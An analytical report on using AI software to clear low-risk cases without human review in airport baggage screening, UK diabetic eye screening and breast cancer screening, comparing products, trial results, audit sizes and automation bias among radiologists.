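SeeTrue AI (2026) says its software received Dutch certification in April 2025 and passed ECAC's tests the following January. Smiths Detection's software followed in April 2026. ECAC's (2026) list for this kind of software, updated on 28 July, includes only these two developers. Bielby (2026), in *Smiths Detection’s automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification*, reports that the Smiths system is approved for "alarm-only" screening, in which operators view only the images that trigger an alarm. This is autonomous triage, much like level 1 screening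 of hold baggage.

Cabin bags are harder to clear automatically because the software must recognise guns, knives and other objects as well as explosives. The EU Global Threats programme's *AI-powered Weapons Detection in X-ray and CT Scanning Systems* (2026) reports that outsiders have struggled to verify manufacturers' claims, and that developers lack training images of rare items such as firearm parts. The underlying study suggests a shared European image library. This would help developers and testers with known weapons, but tests would also need regular updates as weapons change.

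In an experiment with professional screeners, Huegli and colleagues found that people missed more knives when the explosives software had marked something else in the bag. The researchers suggest sending every bag with an explosives alarm straight to a further inspection, or giving screeners clearer instructions. The finding supports automatic referral but not automatic clearance, because a bag with a knife and no explosives may raise no explosives alarm. If an airport stops having screeners check bags without an explosives alarm, it depends entirely on the prohibited-items software to find the knife.

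## Diabetic eye screening in the United Kingdom

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that high blood sugar does to the small blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. It can cause blindness, but it usually has no symptoms at the stage when it is easiest to treat. All four UK nations therefore invite people with diabetes to have their retinas photographed every one or two years from the age of 12. A person looks at every set of photographs in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, but in Scotland software has cleared some sets on its own since 2011.

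Screening services can measure their errors on far more real cases than airports can. In 2017, about a third of people with diabetes in the UK had retinopathy and 12% had a form that threatened their sight, according to the UK National Screening Committee's *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026). The committee advises ministers on screening, and the paper is an external review of whether England should automate part of the screening.

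### The English pathway and its audit

In England, screening staff widen the patient's pupils with drops and take two photographs of each eye. A primary grader then gives one grade for retinopathy (R) and one for maculopathy (M), which is damage to the centre of the retina.

| Grade | Meaning | What usually follows |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | No retinopathy | Screening again in one or two years |
| R1 | Background (mild) retinopathy | The same, if there is no maculopathy |
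| R2 | Pre-proliferative retinopathy, with more widespread damage | Closer surveillance or hospital |
| R3 | Proliferative retinopathy, with fragile new blood vessels | Hospital, or surveillance if treated and stable |
| M0 | No maculopathy | Depends on the R grade |
| M1 | Maculopathy, from early changes to swelling that needs treatment | Closer surveillance or hospital |
| U | Ungradable photographs | Examination with a slit lamp, a type of microscope |

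Grades R2, R3 and M1 count as referable disease. After two consecutive results without referable disease, people are screened every two years instead of every year.

Secondary graders re-read every case that the primary grader marks R1, R2 or M1. If the two disagree, an arbitration grader decides. Cases marked R3 or ungradable go straight to a senior grader, who confirms whether the patient needs a hospital appointment.

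In the random audit mentioned earlier, secondary graders also re-read 10% of the cases marked R0M0, meaning no retinopathy and no maculopathy. Only one person reads each of the other 90%, so England already accepts a single reading for most normal results.

### Replacing the first grader or filtering cases for them

In 2024, the committee received a proposal to replace the primary grader in England with software. Secondary graders would read every case in which the software found disease or could not process the photographs, plus a random 10% of the cases it cleared. Nobody would look at the remaining 90%. This 10% audit would be the same size as the current one, but it would be the only human check on normal results rather than the second.

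The software could also filter cases before they reach primary graders, who would then read only the cases it refers and a small sample of those it clears. They would pass abnormal cases on to secondary graders, as they do now.

Whether software filters cases before the primary grader or replaces that grader, it clears the same people and misses the same cases. The two arrangements differ in what happens to referred cases. With a filter, someone with retinopathy still gets up to three human readings. Replacing the primary grader removes one of those readings, so the secondary grader is the first person to see the photographs. This saves more work but relies more on the secondary grader.

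### Eight products tested on the same photographs

*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for England. The researchers invited the makers of 25 products to submit their software within 15 months, and eight accepted. Companies that expected poor results may have stayed away, as the researchers acknowledge, so these eight products may be better than the market as a whole.

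The researchers ran all eight products on the photographs from every visit to the North East London screening programme in 2021 and 2022. The 202,886 visits produced about 1.2 million images, and none of the companies had used any of them to develop its software. The analysis covered the 201,438 visits with complete human grades, by 126,365 people. The reference standard was the final human grade for the worse eye.

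The table shows the percentage of visits that each product would have referred to a person, by final human grade. The last column gives the miss rate, which is the share of cleared cases that had referable disease, leaving out ungradable photographs.

| Product | R0M0 (false alarms) | R1M1 | R2 | R3 | All visits | Miss rate among cleared cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRISTi | 38.9% | 83.7% | 98.0% | 98.7% | 49.8% | 3.2% |
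| EyeArt | 26.4% | 97.8% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 48.5% | 0.4% |
| EyeCheckup | 50.6% | 94.8% | 99.6% | 97.5% | 64.9% | 1.5% |
| MONA | 4.3% | 79.9% | 98.4% | 96.8% | 22.8% | 2.5% |
| NEC | 61.4% | 98.3% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 73.5% | 0.6% |
| OphtAI | 13.2% | 87.3% | 98.5% | 95.8% | 34.1% | 1.9% |
| Remidio | 8.6% | 83.5% | 98.9% | 97.1% | 28.3% | 2.2% |
| Retmarker | 18.2% | 79.5% | 96.7% | 97.7% | 32.7% | 3.0% |

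All eight systems were good at finding the more advanced disease. Their sensitivity varied much more for R1M1 (mild retinopathy with maculopathy), which made up about three quarters of the 24,479 visits with referable disease. Overall sensitivity to referable disease therefore ranged from 83.7% for Retmarker to 98.7% for NEC.

England requires its human graders to have a sensitivity above 85% and a specificity above 80% for referable disease. Only Remidio meets both requirements. However, the specificity requirement exists to prevent unnecessary hospital appointments, and a false alarm from triage software leads only to another reading.

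NEC was slightly more sensitive than EyeArt but had a higher miss rate among cleared cases, because it cleared only about half as many. If a service switched from NEC to EyeArt, it would clear about 50,000 more of these visits and miss about 120 more people with referable disease, or one extra miss for roughly every 400 readings saved.

Switching from EyeArt to MONA would clear another 52,000 visits but miss about 3,400 more people, one for every 15 readings saved. Few services would accept that if they took every miss equally seriously, but most of those 3,400 people have early maculopathy (R1M1). If only R2 and R3 count, MONA misses about 105 more people than EyeArt, one for about every 500 readings saved. The case for the less sensitive products therefore depends on how much a delay harms people with early maculopathy.

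Rudnicka and colleagues give some evidence that the harm from a false all-clear is usually small. They looked at 18,887 visits with referable disease by people whose eyesight was still good. Depending on the product, the software cleared between 5 and 24 people who were urgently referred to hospital for retinopathy, and between 6 and 56 others who were also referred to hospital for it. Most of the other people it cleared had further photographs within one, three or six months. After a false all-clear, they would have waited one or two years, and the same software might then have missed the disease again.

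Several products could also be made more sensitive without retraining. English graders have access to a patient's visual acuity, but the software in this study was given only photographs. When the researchers also referred everyone with a visual acuity of 6/12 or worse, the lowest sensitivity among the eight products rose from 84% to 87%. The lowest share of visits referred rose from 23% to 35%, so this safeguard would give human graders more images to read.

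### Photographs that nobody could grade

The miss rates in the table exclude about 5,600 visits that human graders finally recorded as ungradable. Rudnicka and colleagues also report sensitivity with these visits included, and comparing the two sets of figures shows how many the software cleared.

EyeArt referred about 96% of the ungradable visits, NEC about 84% and MONA about 36%. MONA would have given a normal result to about 3,600 people whom the human graders could not clear. If ungradable visits that the software cleared count as misses, MONA's miss rate among cleared cases rises from 2.5% to 4.8%, and EyeArt's rises from 0.4% to 0.6%. The software may have been able to read some photographs that people could not, but a service would need to confirm this before relying on those normal results.

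### Why the study favours the human grader

Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that all eight products detected R2 and R3 at least as well as primary graders did. They also warn that the comparison favours the primary graders because of which cases the secondary graders re-read.

If a primary grader overlooks R2 and marks the case R0M0, there is a 90% chance that nobody re-reads it. R0M0 then becomes the final grade, and the study counts the primary grader as correct. If the software detects the disease, the study records a false alarm. This is a form of verification bias, and it affects a large part of the data, since well over 100,000 of the normal results had only one human reading.

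The audit gives a rough estimate of the effect. Primary graders recorded some retinopathy in 99.4% of the visits with a final grade of R2, but not in the other 23 or so. If they had graded all 23 as normal and the random 10% audit had caught them, there would be about 230 such visits in total, and the graders' sensitivity would be about 94% instead of 99.4%. The true figure may lie between the two, because the graders probably marked some of the 23 as ungradable, and a senior grader sees all ungradable cases.

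The software's measured sensitivity could be too high or too low. Patients whose disease both the primary grader and the software overlooked are recorded as disease-free in the reference standard, so they do not count as misses for either. If the software finds these hard cases less often than other cases, its true sensitivity is lower than the figure in the table. Its true false alarm rate is almost certainly lower than measured, because some of its apparent false alarms were correct.

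For R2, the fairer human comparison is the 99.4% of visits in which the primary grader recorded any retinopathy, because a case marked R1 also goes to a secondary grader. The researchers based their conclusion on the 95.4% that primary graders marked as referable. Only EyeArt, EyeCheckup and NEC beat 99.4%. For R3, the corresponding human figure is 98.4%, which EyeArt, NEC and DRISTi beat. Verification bias inflates both human figures, so a product that falls slightly short of them may still be as good as a primary grader. The evidence is strongest for EyeArt and NEC, which beat both figures despite this bias.

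### Ethnicity and age

Retinas differ in pigmentation, and software trained mainly on one ethnic group may do worse on another. Rudnicka and colleagues chose the size of their study to test for this. White people made 32% of the visits, Black people 17% and South Asian people 39%. The table gives sensitivity to referable disease, excluding ungradable photographs.

| Product | White | Black | South Asian | Under 30 | 75 and over |
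|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRISTi | 91.0% | 83.9% | 86.4% | 79.4% | 88.9% |
| EyeArt | 97.8% | 98.5% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| EyeCheckup | 96.4% | 94.2% | 96.1% | 97.3% | 93.7% |
| MONA | 82.5% | 84.0% | 84.6% | 90.2% | 76.2% |
| NEC | 99.1% | 98.2% | 98.6% | 99.8% | 97.9% |
| OphtAI | 92.4% | 87.4% | 89.3% | 97.3% | 85.2% |
| Remidio | 87.8% | 85.3% | 87.1% | 92.3% | 82.2% |
| Retmarker | 87.6% | 80.3% | 82.8% | 89.8% | 81.9% |

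The gaps were mostly in R1M1. For R2 and R3, each product's sensitivity typically varied by less than two percentage points between groups, although it varied by up to seven points with age. The researchers found no systematic bias by ethnicity, sex or deprivation. That conclusion fits the results for advanced disease, but DRISTi and Retmarker each missed a noticeably larger share of referable disease in Black patients than in White patients.

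These two products also raised fewer false alarms for Black patients. DRISTi referred 38% of Black patients without referable disease, compared with 54% of White patients. When sensitivity and false alarms are both lower in one group, the software may simply be giving that group lower scores, so a single threshold leads to fewer referrals. A lower threshold for Black patients might close much of the gap, but a service would need to test this on its own cases first.

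EyeArt was about equally sensitive in all three ethnic groups. Among patients without referable disease, however, it referred 48% of Black patients and 36% of White patients. An unnecessary referral is much less serious for patients than a missed case, because a grader then reads the photographs, but a clinic with many Black patients would save less time.

Older people have more cataracts and smaller pupils, which make retinal photographs harder for both people and software to grade. At the North East London programme and another in South East London, human primary graders recognised active proliferative retinopathy as referable in 99.4% of cases in people under 30 but 91.7% in people aged 75 or over. A decline in software's detection rate with patient age is therefore not in itself a reason to prefer human graders.

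### How much reading the software would save

Rudnicka and colleagues estimate that software could remove 26% to 77% of visits from human grading, counting only the first reading. The saving for the whole service also depends on whether the software replaces primary graders or filters cases for them. The table gives approximate numbers of readings for the same 201,438 visits, assuming that each stage has a 10% audit and that primary graders would have given each case its final grade.

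| Arrangement | Primary readings | Secondary readings | Fall in total readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human graders only | 201,400 | 75,300 | |
| EyeArt replaces the primary grader | 0 | 108,000 | 61% |
| EyeArt as a filter | 108,000 | 60,700 | 39% |
| NEC replaces the primary grader | 0 | 153,300 | 45% |
| NEC as a filter | 153,300 | 69,300 | 20% |

If NEC replaced the primary graders, the secondary graders would do twice as many readings as they do now. More than 80% of their current cases show some retinopathy, but this would fall to about 54% with EyeArt and 41% with NEC. The baggage experiments found that people overlook a larger share of targets when targets become rarer, although the targets in those experiments became far rarer than retinopathy would here.

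The table leaves out arbitration. NEC would refer about 81,000 normal visits, and much of the saving would disappear if a third person had to settle every disagreement between the software and a secondary grader. A service that uses software as the primary grader therefore needs to let secondary graders overrule most false alarms on their own, which removes a safeguard that English patients have now.

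### Scotland's experience with iGradingM

In Scotland, staff take one photograph of each eye and use drops only if small pupils have spoiled the picture. A program called iGradingM then clears the sets in which it detects no retinopathy. A level 1 grader reads the sets with any retinopathy and those the program cannot grade, and passes any that still look abnormal or ungradable to level 2. Cases with more than mild retinopathy, or with maculopathy, go on to level 3.

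In a 2024 study, Fleming and others found that the iGradingM software was less sensitive than human graders to retinopathy of any grade. They used 744 images from the Scottish programme's external quality checks, with the majority opinion of seven to nine ophthalmologists as the reference standard. According to the UK National Screening Committee's review, the human graders had a sensitivity of 95.8% and a specificity of 75.3%. The full Scottish pathway, in which iGradingM is followed by up to three people, was also less sensitive in its final grades than the human graders. Putting software first carries this risk because later graders never see the cases it clears.

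The result cannot be taken as the miss rate in everyday screening, because the researchers deliberately included many difficult images and cases of referable disease. About 91% of the images showed retinopathy, compared with roughly a third of people with diabetes in the UK. The graders were also reading test images outside their normal work, which may have made them more careful. "Any retinopathy" also includes mild changes, for which patients would still return at the normal interval. Scotland could still be missing little serious disease, but the study is a good reason to check by having people re-read a random sample of what iGradingM clears.

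### The committee's two reviews

The UK National Screening Committee first considered automated grading for England in 2021 and wanted further research before it was introduced, according to the committee's *Automated grading in diabetic eye screening*. Its June 2021 paper, *Major programme modification*, found two of the committee's criteria unmet: acceptability to patients and staff, and value for money. The evidence review at the time found that one earlier version of EyeArt was safe and cost-effective, but recommended more independent research.

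The UK National Screening Committee's second review, dated 25 March 2026, covers research published since June 2020 and assesses the new proposal against four criteria.

| Criterion | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A simple, safe, precise and validated test | Met for some products |
| 5 | Known test values in the population and an agreed cut-off | Met for some products |
| 11 | Good evidence that the programme reduces illness or death | Not met |
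| 14 | Value for money | Not met |

To assess accuracy, the reviewers concentrated on seven studies from the UK and similar countries. They considered the North East London study the largest and most applicable, despite its biased reference standard. From its results, they judged EyeArt, EyeCheckup and NEC comparable to human graders in sensitivity to referable disease, including across age and ethnic groups, and the other five products less sensitive. Their conclusion is stricter than that of Rudnicka and colleagues because it counts early maculopathy as well as R2 and R3. It is the safer basis for a first trial, since a service that starts with a more sensitive product can relax its threshold later.

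The studies from abroad are less informative, partly because most of them took photographs differently from the English programme. In Denmark, a product called RetinaLyze matched human graders on sensitivity and specificity, but only at a threshold that the researchers had not fixed in advance. At a lower threshold, it found 96.8% of retinopathy but cleared only 51.7% of people without it. A study of American veterans compared seven algorithms, two of which were clearly less sensitive than the human graders. The published results do not identify the algorithms, so a service could not use them to choose a product.

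The reviewers found no randomised trial of the effects of automation. The best evidence came from four before-and-after studies in Spain and the United States, none of them in an organised national or regional programme. These studies measured outcomes such as attendance and referrals, but not whether fewer people lost their sight. The reviewers also found no British study of value for money published since 2020. An earlier estimate, cited by Rudnicka and colleagues, was that software would save £8–10 million a year if it triaged about two million people, but this was based on older versions of the software.

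Nobody has yet compared the final grades from an English-style pathway in which software grades first with those from one in which a person does. Retrospective tests cannot make this comparison because they cannot show how secondary graders would behave when most normal cases no longer reach them through a primary grader. The reviewers therefore propose an in-service evaluation, in which some screening centres would use the most promising products on real patients. It would test software in either role and measure workload, costs, the number of people who need treatment and the accuracy of the whole pathway. The centres would also report results by age, sex and ethnicity.

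### A larger audit at the start

For such an evaluation, the UK National Screening Committee's reviewers suggest that people re-read a larger share of cleared cases, at least temporarily. They do not say how much larger.

Over two years in North East London, EyeArt would have cleared about 104,000 visits, including about 440 with referable disease. A 10% audit of cleared visits would include about 44 of those, enough for a reasonable estimate of the overall miss rate. But only about 20 of the 440 had R2 or R3, so the audit would include about two of them, or one a year, which is too few for one centre to tell whether serious misses had doubled.

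A national programme ten times the size would expect to find about ten serious misses a year in its audit if every centre used the same software and pooled its results. This matches the earlier example, so an alarm set at 16 would have about an 84% chance of detecting a doubling in serious misses within a year. A single centre that re-read half its cleared cases would still expect to find only five a year.

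It would be better to start by having graders read every cleared case for a limited period, without seeing the software's result. This would save no work during that period, but it would protect every patient. It would also avoid the main flaw in the London study if a second person independently read the cases that the first called normal. Centres could then reduce the audit in steps, and increase it again after each software update.

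A 10% audit can estimate the miss rate more precisely for software than for an individual grader, because it checks more of the software's results. North East London has 40 graders and recorded about 66,000 normal visits a year. If the graders shared these equally, the audit would check about 165 of each grader's normal results a year. Even if all 165 were correct, the grader's miss rate could still be as high as 1.8% by the rule of three. An audit of EyeArt would check about 5,200 cases a year, and if all were correct, the upper limit would be below 0.1%. However, a fault in the software affects every patient at once, whereas a careless grader affects only some of them.

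The UK National Screening Committee held a public consultation on the review from May to 3 August 2026. When it opened the consultation, the committee repeated that it did not currently recommend automated grading and promised to consider the responses before updating its position (*UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence*, 2026). It mentioned no decision in its August blog posts or in the headlines of its latest posts in October (UK National Screening Committee, 2026).

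## Breast screening without a radiologist for low-risk mammograms

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. Double reading, in which two people examine each mammogram, is standard in European screening programmes, although fewer than 1% of the women screened have cancer. AI could do much of this work. Researchers have tested it on women as they came for breast screening, but nobody has yet run such a test in English eye screening.

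Three trials used AI to set how many people read each mammogram: AITIC in Spain, MASAI in Sweden and EDITH in England. Only AITIC tested autonomous triage, in which no radiologist reads the low-risk mammograms.

| | AITIC | MASAI | EDITH, triage group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women in the whole trial | 31,301 | 105,934 | 660,000 planned |
| Readers for low-risk mammograms | None | One | One |
| Readers for the others | Two | Two | Two |
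| Fall in readings | 63.6% | 44.2% | Not yet known |

A programme in which two people read each mammogram can cut its readings by at most half if one person still reads each one. MASAI came close to that limit. To cut more, a programme has to stop having a person read every mammogram.

### The Córdoba trial

*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of AITIC, which ran at the screening unit in Córdoba from March 2022 to January 2024. The women were aged 50 to 71 and came for the routine screening that Córdoba offers every two years. Software called Transpara gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. Under the AI strategy, a score of 1 to 7 counted as a normal result with no human reading. Two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help.

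The trial had a paired design, so every mammogram went through both strategies. Two radiologists read each one without AI, as usual, including those the AI would have cleared. The researchers could therefore see which cancers the clearing rule would have missed, and no woman had to rely on the AI alone.

The researchers set a relative non-inferiority margin of 5% for both cancer detection and recalls. To show that the AI strategy was non-inferior on detection, they had to rule out a loss of more than 5% of the cancers that standard reading found, or about 10 of 198. For recalls, they had to rule out an increase of more than 5%, which would take the rate from 4.8% to above about 5.0%.

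OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives the main results.

| | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 13.2% | 13.2% |

Cancer detection was 15.2% higher with the AI strategy than with standard reading (95% confidence interval 6.6% to 24.4%). Recalls were also 14.8% higher (9.0% to 20.6%), with the whole interval above the 5% margin. The AI strategy recalled about 220 more women and found 30 more cancers, or about one for every seven extra recalls. Ordinary recalls find cancer at about the same rate, so a programme might well accept the increase. The 63.6% fall in workload doesn't include the work of examining those 220 women, because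 it covers only screening readings.

### What clearing the mammograms cost

The two strategies together found 252 cancers. Both found 174 of them, the AI strategy alone found 54 and standard reading alone found 24. Eleven of those 24 were on low-scoring mammograms, which nobody read under the AI strategy. Radiologists using the AI missed the other 13.

The AI would have cleared 19,917 mammograms with 11 known misses, a rate of 0.055%, or about one in 1,800 cleared cases. Allowing for chance, the rate could be between one in 3,600 and one in 1,000. If the unit had cleared the same number at random, it would have missed about 160 of the 252 cancers.

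The AI strategy found extra cancers only on mammograms that people read. On those, it found 54 cancers that standard reading missed and missed 13 that standard reading found. On the mammograms cleared without a radiologist, it could miss cancers but not find extra ones. If the unit had given radiologists AI support for scores of 8 to 10 and kept standard double reading for the rest, it would have found 239 cancers instead of 228.

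Clearing therefore missed 11 of those 239 cancers, or 4.6%, with a plausible range of about 2% to 8%. AITIC shows that AI support combined with clearing beats unaided double reading. A programme that already gives its radiologists AI support would detect fewer cancers if it added clearing, and based on the trial's data, the loss could exceed 5%.

Radiologists avoid 39,834 readings, or about 3,600 for each known cancer missed. Under the threshold rule, a programme that considers missing one cancer worse than doing about 3,600 extra readings should keep having radiologists read these mammograms.

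It could also keep one reader instead of two. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, says in *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) that 91% of the missed cancers had each been detected by only one of the two standard readers, which fits 10 of the 11. A reader picked at random from the two would therefore have found about six of the 11.

The company compares the 11 cancers missed with Transpara to the 54 missed without it, but omits the 13 that radiologists missed while using Transpara. The like-for-like comparison is 24 to 54, which still favours the AI strategy.

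### Two-dimensional mammograms and tomosynthesis

In Córdoba, 17,333 women had two-dimensional mammograms. The other 13,968 had tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into images of thin slices of the breast. The numbers of cleared mammograms below are estimates based on the reductions in workload.

| | Two-dimensional | Tomosynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in readings | 62.1% | 65.5% |
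| Change in cancers found | 1.6 more per 1,000 women | Little change |
| Change in women recalled | Up 1.3 percentage points | Little change |
| Cleared mammograms | About 10,800 | About 9,100 |
| Known cancers among them | 2 | 9 |
| Known miss rate | 1 in 5,400 | 1 in 1,000 |

The known miss rate was about five times as high with tomosynthesis. If cleared mammograms of both kinds were equally likely to contain a known cancer, nine or more of the 11 known cancers would be in tomosynthesis mammograms only about 2% of the time.

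The AI may be worse at reading tomosynthesis. Or radiologists may see subtle cancers better in the slices, so the standard readings exposed more of the AI's misses. In that case, the two-dimensional mammograms the AI cleared could contain just as many cancers that nobody noticed. Following up the women could help show which explanation is right.

For now, the case for clearing mammograms without a radiologist is weaker in programmes that use tomosynthesis. They would save slightly more reading, but the trial gives little reason to expect that extra cancers found elsewhere would make up for the ones they miss.

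### Why later cancers are a better test

AITIC's count of 11 leaves out cancers that both the AI and the standard readers missed, and the Manchester smear trial had the same gap.

Earlier research had the same weakness. AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload* describes a study that concluded the lowest-scoring 60% of mammograms could go unread without missing any cancer that screening would otherwise have found. That result measures only agreement with radiologists, who miss cancers themselves.

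A better test is to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. This count does not depend on what the screening readers noticed. Interval cancers are also typically more aggressive than cancers found at screening, as Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains, so they matter more to the women screened.

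Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, show how much the choice of test matters. They ran two versions of Transpara on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations from 2009 to 2018. Radiologists had found 737 cancers at screening, and another 200 appeared within two years. The table shows how many of these cancers each version scored 1 to 7 and so would have cleared.

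| | Version 1.7, used in Córdoba | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that radiologists had found | 32 | 10 |
| Interval cancers | 61 | 67 |
| Total | 93 | 77 |

The update cut misses by more than two thirds when they were measured by agreement with radiologists, but by only about a sixth when interval cancers were included. Training and testing software mainly on cancers that radiologists have found may improve its detection of only those kinds of cancers.

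Having radiologists read these mammograms would not have prevented the interval cancers in the table, because two radiologists had already passed those women's mammograms as normal. Interval cancers do count towards a woman's remaining risk after an all-clear. With version 1.7, about one in 860 women with a low score was diagnosed with cancer within two years, compared with one in 2,500 counting only cancers found at screening.

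The Norwegian data also show what a more cautious threshold would achieve. These figures are for version 2.1.

| Score | Examinations | Cancers found by radiologists | Interval cancers | Examinations read per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 56,517 | 4 | 35 | 14,100 |
| 6–7 | 23,966 | 6 | 32 | 4,000 |
| 8 | 13,075 | 10 | 17 | 1,300 |
| 9 | 11,546 | 28 | 27 | 410 |
| 10 | 12,605 | 689 | 89 | 18 |

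If a programme cleared only examinations with scores of 1 to 5, radiologists would not read 48% of examinations, and the programme would miss four of the 737 cancers that radiologists found. Clearing scores of 6 and 7 as well would raise the unread share to 68% and miss six more cancers. All the examinations were two-dimensional mammograms from one make of machine, so a programme that uses tomosynthesis could not rely on these figures.

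Some interval cancers grow after the screening and others don't show up on the images, so an interval cancer isn't always a reading error. For *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), three Norwegian radiologists re-examined the tomosynthesis images from before 46 interval cancers, knowing where each cancer had appeared. Transpara had given 19 of the 46 a low score. The radiologists saw nothing that justified a recall in 12 of those 19, and an obvious cancer in only one. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), a similar Swiss review of 119 interval cancers, found no visible sign of cancer in 82.

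Counting only interval cancers can also miss errors. A slow-growing cancer that the AI missed may cause no symptoms for years and be found only at the next screening or later, so a programme needs to count cancers found in the next round too.

A randomised trial is the best way to account for cancers that were invisible or not yet there. Both groups should have about the same number of these cancers, so a reliable difference in interval cancers must come from how the programme read the mammograms. AITIC could not make this comparison because every woman went through both strategies.

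### MASAI's results with one reader

In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned women at four Swedish sites to standard double reading or AI-supported screening between April 2021 and December 2022. According to Larsen and colleagues, in the AI group one radiologist read mammograms that the AI scored 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10. The radiologists also saw the areas that the AI marked as suspicious.

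*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports an early analysis that found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and 44.2% fewer readings with AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) then reported outcomes over the next two years in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The counts below are from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

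| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided to accept up to 20% more interval cancers with AI. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI-supported screening narrowly met that limit. According to the press release that ecancer reproduces, AI "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group also had fewer large and aggressive interval cancers, which is encouraging, although the researchers present those figures only descriptively.

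Finding slow-growing cancers raises sensitivity even if it prevents no interval cancers, because sensitivity here means cancers found at screening divided by those plus interval cancers. Radiologists found 76 more cancers with AI, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the 76 would probably have surfaced after more than two years, or never. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the control group did, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

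The same caution applies to AITIC, whose AI strategy found 10.1% more invasive cancers but 35% more carcinomas in situ, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. Some carcinomas in situ would never cause harm, and women who have them treated go through unnecessary treatment. The 30 extra cancers found may therefore not offset the 11 missed ones as fully as the totals suggest.

MASAI gives good evidence for replacing the second reader with AI support on most mammograms, but no direct evidence on removing the first reader as well. Gommers said in the press release that the trial does not support replacing health professionals, because at least one radiologist still read each mammogram.

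Even a trial as large as MASAI would probably be too small to test that further step. The 11 known misses in AITIC amount to 0.35 per 1,000 women screened. If clearing mammograms without a radiologist added that many interval cancers to the 1.76 per 1,000 seen with standard screening in MASAI, a trial of the same size would have only about a one in four chance of detecting the rise. For an 80% chance, it would need about half a million women. It would be more practical to follow up everyone whose mammogram has a low score and have radiologists review the earlier images of those who develop cancer.

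### What the last reader is worth

The first reading may not take much of a programme's staff time. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* reports that radiologists in the Norwegian programme spent 6.5 full-time years reading 247,122 screening examinations in 2024. That was 9% of their working time, which also covers examining recalled women and patients with symptoms. If the percentages from Spain and Sweden carried over to Norway, AITIC's approach would save about 4.1 full-time years and MASAI's about 2.9. Leaving low-risk mammograms unread would therefore free little more than one full-time post nationwide beyond MASAI's saving, and probably less, because normal mammograms are quick to read.

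How much a radiologist adds to safety depends on what they do with a mammogram that the AI has called low risk. Automation bias could make their reading less useful than it looks.

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with help from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. For each mammogram, the system suggested a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram looks, and the radiologists chose their own. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but wrong for 12 of the other 40.

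| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists chose the right category less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment exaggerates the problem for a working clinic, because the researchers made up the suggestions and 30% of those in the main set were wrong. According to Diagnostic Imaging, a trade magazine, the study also did not measure how the same radiologists performed without AI. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to classify anyway.

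Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, made that comparison with a real product, Lunit. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again with it six weeks later. The AI had failed to mark a cancer in 14 of the mammograms. The readers' median sensitivity for those cancers fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking cameras showed that they also fixed their gaze on points in these images slightly less often with AI.

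False alarms misled the readers less easily. On 14 normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. This matters for triage because a reader who checks low-risk mammograms will mostly see images the AI has not marked.

The study was small, and the AI was wrong on nearly half the cases, a far higher error rate than in ordinary screening. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the readers also had little experience of working with AI. With more experience, they could have learned to distrust the product, or come to rely on it more after months of good results.

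Pesapane points out in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a week after the journal *Radiology* published the full study, it published another in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection towards that of breast specialists. Both results can be true, because AI can help readers overall and still make them worse at finding the cancers it misses. Those are the only cancers that a human check of cleared mammograms could catch.

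The Córdoba figures give a rough idea of the effect. One of the standard readers would have found about six of the 11 cancers on low-risk mammograms. If seeing the AI's result reduced that reader's sensitivity by the same proportion as in the British study, the reader would find about three, and radiologists would do about 6,000 readings for each cancer found.

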